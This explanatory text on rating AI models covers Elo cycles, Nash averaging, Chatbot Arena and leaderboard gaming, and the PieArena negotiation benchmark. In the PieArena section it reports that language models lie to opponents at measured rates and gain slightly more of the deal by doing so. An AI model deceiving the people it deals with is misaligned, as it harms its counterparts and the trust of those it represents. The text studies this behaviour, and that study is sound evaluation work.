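The usual way is the Elo system from chess. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}$$

The Elo rating system is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences on a different scale. After a game between players $i$ and $j$, $i$'s rating changes by $\eta(S-p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 if $i$ wins and 0 if $i$ loses, $p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability that $i$ wins, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. A player rated 100 points higher than their opponent should win 64 per cent of the time. With $\eta=32$, that player gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss.

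The formula assumes that advantages add up. Suppose each of 20 successive versions of a model wins 52 per cent of its games against the version before. Each step is worth about 14 points, so the last version should be about 278 points above the original and beat it 83 per cent of the time. But if the versions are going round a cycle, the last may be no better than the original.

Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. All three win half their games on average, so they have equal ratings, and the formula predicts an even match between any two. Now add an exact copy of C to the tournament:

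| | Average win rate before | Average win rate with the copy | Elo rating with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 43% | −35 |
| B | 50% | 57% | +35 |
| C and its copy | 50% | 50% | 0 |

B now leads because there are two opponents of the kind that B beats, although nobody's play has changed. The ratings also predict that B will beat A 60 per cent of the time, but A wins 70 per cent of their games.

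*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example with three Go programs: two versions of AlphaGo, and Zen. The first version beat the second in 70 per cent of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Giving each program two extra numbers to describe such cycles made all three predictions correct, but the main rating was still an average over opponents, so adding copies of a program could still change it.

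### Ratings that resist copies

Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed, removes the effect of copies. It uses a game in which two players each choose a program to enter in a match, and each player's payoff is the logarithm of the odds that their program wins. The game is zero-sum, so it has an equilibrium in which each player chooses among the programs with fixed probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probability most evenly. A program's rating is its average payoff against an opponent chosen with those probabilities. In the example above, A and B each have a probability of 1/3, while C and its copy have 1/6 each. All the ratings are zero, as they were without the copy.

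One drawback is that small changes in the results can cause large jumps in the ratings. Suppose C beats A only 51 per cent of the time instead of 70. All three programs still tie. If the figure then slips to 49 per cent, A beats both of the others and gets all the probability. B drops from joint first to a clear last, although its own results haven't changed.

With this method, users also don't choose what matters, and the result depends on which programs and tasks are in the data. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player ranked level with the best programs. They think an ordinary average had favoured the programs because the benchmark included too many games that suit them.

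Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents a method for games with more players and other payoffs in which copies don't affect the ratings. But ignoring copies is not always desirable. If a thousand people ask for help with the same kind of letter, a developer may want that task to count a thousand times. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposes ranking agents by voting methods instead, and reports some counter-intuitive results from ignoring copied tasks.

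### Arenas for language models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people submit prompts, compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo-style ratings, so the mix of prompts affects the ranking. Suppose one model wins 60 per cent of votes against another on programming but only 40 per cent on personal advice. The models tie if the two topics are equally common. If three-quarters of the prompts are about programming, the first model wins 55 per cent of votes and leads by about 35 rating points.

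Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated what happens when developers try to maximise such ratings. At each step, the simulation chose the candidate with the highest Elo rating as the new model. Over time, the models specialised in the skills most common in the prompts and neglected the others. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, a common way to build a test set, made the specialisation worse.

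Their alternative treats evaluation as a game with three players. The first chooses a prompt, and the other two each choose a model to answer it. The first player earns more when the two answers differ clearly in quality. The second is rewarded when the judge prefers its model's answer. The third is rewarded for beating the second player's model, with a penalty for picking the same one. A model's rating is how much the second player would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium. The game can have many equilibria, so the researchers select one with a rule that counts identical prompts as a single prompt.

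They tested this on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen sharply from first place in the Elo ranking. Under the new method, it stayed first even after 500. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may favour its own answers, so the test shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is right. The guarantee also covers only exact copies, though near-copies had a gradual effect.

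The method takes eight verdicts on every prompt for each of the 136 pairs of models. That makes 544,000 verdicts, which would be hard to collect from people. Its ratings also depend heavily on the few prompts that separate the strongest models, so a company choosing a chatbot for routine requests might learn more from a plain average over requests like its own.

No rating formula can correct for results that a developer withholds. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several versions privately on Chatbot Arena and retract scores they didn't want, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by chance, until new votes corrected it. The paper also finds that proprietary models took part in more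 comparisons than open ones, which gave their developers more data. It estimates that training on arena data could raise performance on a test set of similar prompts by up to 112 per cent in relative terms.

### PieArena

Negotiators can be compared without votes. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on scenarios from MBA negotiation courses, including job offers, a patent licence and the price of a repair. Two negotiators exchange messages for up to six rounds, and a program calculates what the final deal is worth to each.

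The researchers add up what the two sides gain compared with walking away, and call this total the pie. It corresponds to the surplus in Bergemann and colleagues' experiments, except that the terms of a deal that covers several issues can also change the size of the pie.

In mirror-play, two copies of a model negotiate with each other. Their average share is always 50 per cent, whatever their skill, but the total value of the deal measures how well they find terms that suit both sides. The study compared models with 23 pairs of business students negotiating a job offer. It also tested each model with extra prompts that made it track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

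| Average share of the largest possible pie | Model alone | With extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Pairs of students | 87.4% | – |
| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

In cross-play, different models negotiated with each other and were ranked by the share of the value each one won. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the leading models in the scenarios with several issues, although copies of it negotiating with each other had created less value than the students did. The cross-play ranking measures skill at claiming value, which is different from skill at creating it.

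Zhu and colleagues replaced Elo with a model that predicts the share itself. If $\theta_i$ is the skill of model $i$, its expected share against model $j$ is

$$\mu=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j+\gamma x+\phi_s)}}$$

where $x$ is 1 if model $i$ speaks first and −1 if it doesn't, $\gamma$ is the effect of speaking first, and $\phi_s$ is the advantage of its role in scenario $s$. On negotiations held back from the fitting, this cut the average squared error by about a quarter compared with Elo. The corrections matter. When two equally skilled models haggled over the repair, one role was worth about 62 per cent of the pie. But each model still has only one skill number, so the method can't represent a cycle any better than Elo can.

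GPT-5 also negotiated with students who had just taken the course. It won 60.3 per cent of the pie in 68 negotiations over the price of a property, but it was always the buyer, and an advantage in that role could explain some or all of its lead. In 40 negotiations over a job offer, with the roles balanced, the students won 53.8 per cent, which was not significantly more than half. The students had received coaching for this kind of task just beforehand. These results compare one model with students from one school.

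### What the value of a deal leaves out

A negotiator's share of the pie is undefined when talks fail, so it has to be read alongside the deal rate. In cross-play, deal rates ranged from 78.9 per cent for ERNIE-4.5 to 96.5 per cent for Grok-4.1-Fast. A negotiator who wins 60 per cent of the pie but reaches a deal in 79 per cent of talks captures about 47 per cent of the available value, slightly less than one who splits every pie evenly and reaches a deal in 96 per cent.

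Deal values also don't show how a model got its result. Judge models labelled lies and scored each negotiator's reputation without knowing which model they were reading. The researchers checked these labels against other judges and human annotators. The lie rate was 11.3 per cent for Grok-4, 33.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 39.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent won about 1.9 percentage points more of the pie, while one with a reputation one standard deviation better won about 1.8 points less. These correlations are small and don't show that lying caused the gains, but a ranking based on deal values alone gives developers no reason to discourage lying.

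Reputation scores don't reliably indicate dishonesty either. GPT-5.2 had one of the two highest scores, despite lying about three times as often as Grok-4. Lying also varied with the task. The lying rate for o4-mini-high was 6.4 per cent in scenarios with several issues and 46.8 per cent in those about price alone, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

Some models reached reasonable deals without being able to calculate what the deals were worth. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated the values correctly only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for GPT-5.2. ERNIE-4.5 broke the rule against accepting less than its walk-away value in 5 per cent of cases. An average over many negotiations can hide such mistakes, which matter to a person whom the model may represent only once.

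### A minimum report for claims about dialogue skill

A developer who claims that training improved a model's skill in dialogue should report at least the following:

1. Results with partners that played no part in training, because a model can learn the habits of a copy or a fixed opponent.
2. Results on tasks held out from training, because a model can master the rules and phrases of one game without improving at others.
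3. Results from several training runs, including the failures. Two of He and colleagues' runs with identical settings were 16 points apart on held-out games after 180 updates.
4. The rule for choosing which stage of training to test. Choosing the stage with the best test score has the same effect as publishing the luckiest of 27 versions, so the choice should depend on separate tasks.
5. Results with people, including the number of conversations and the margin of error. With 400 independent comparisons the margin is about five percentage points, so even a 55 per cent preference is only just distinguishable from an even split.

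The work on hidden-role games by He and colleagues meets the first three requirements, but they used held-out scores to choose the stage of training and had no human players. Their results show why the first two requirements should be tested together. On held-out games, the gain from reinforcement learning was 14.7 percentage points against the familiar opponent but only 5.6 points (from 31.9 to 37.5 per cent) against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced.
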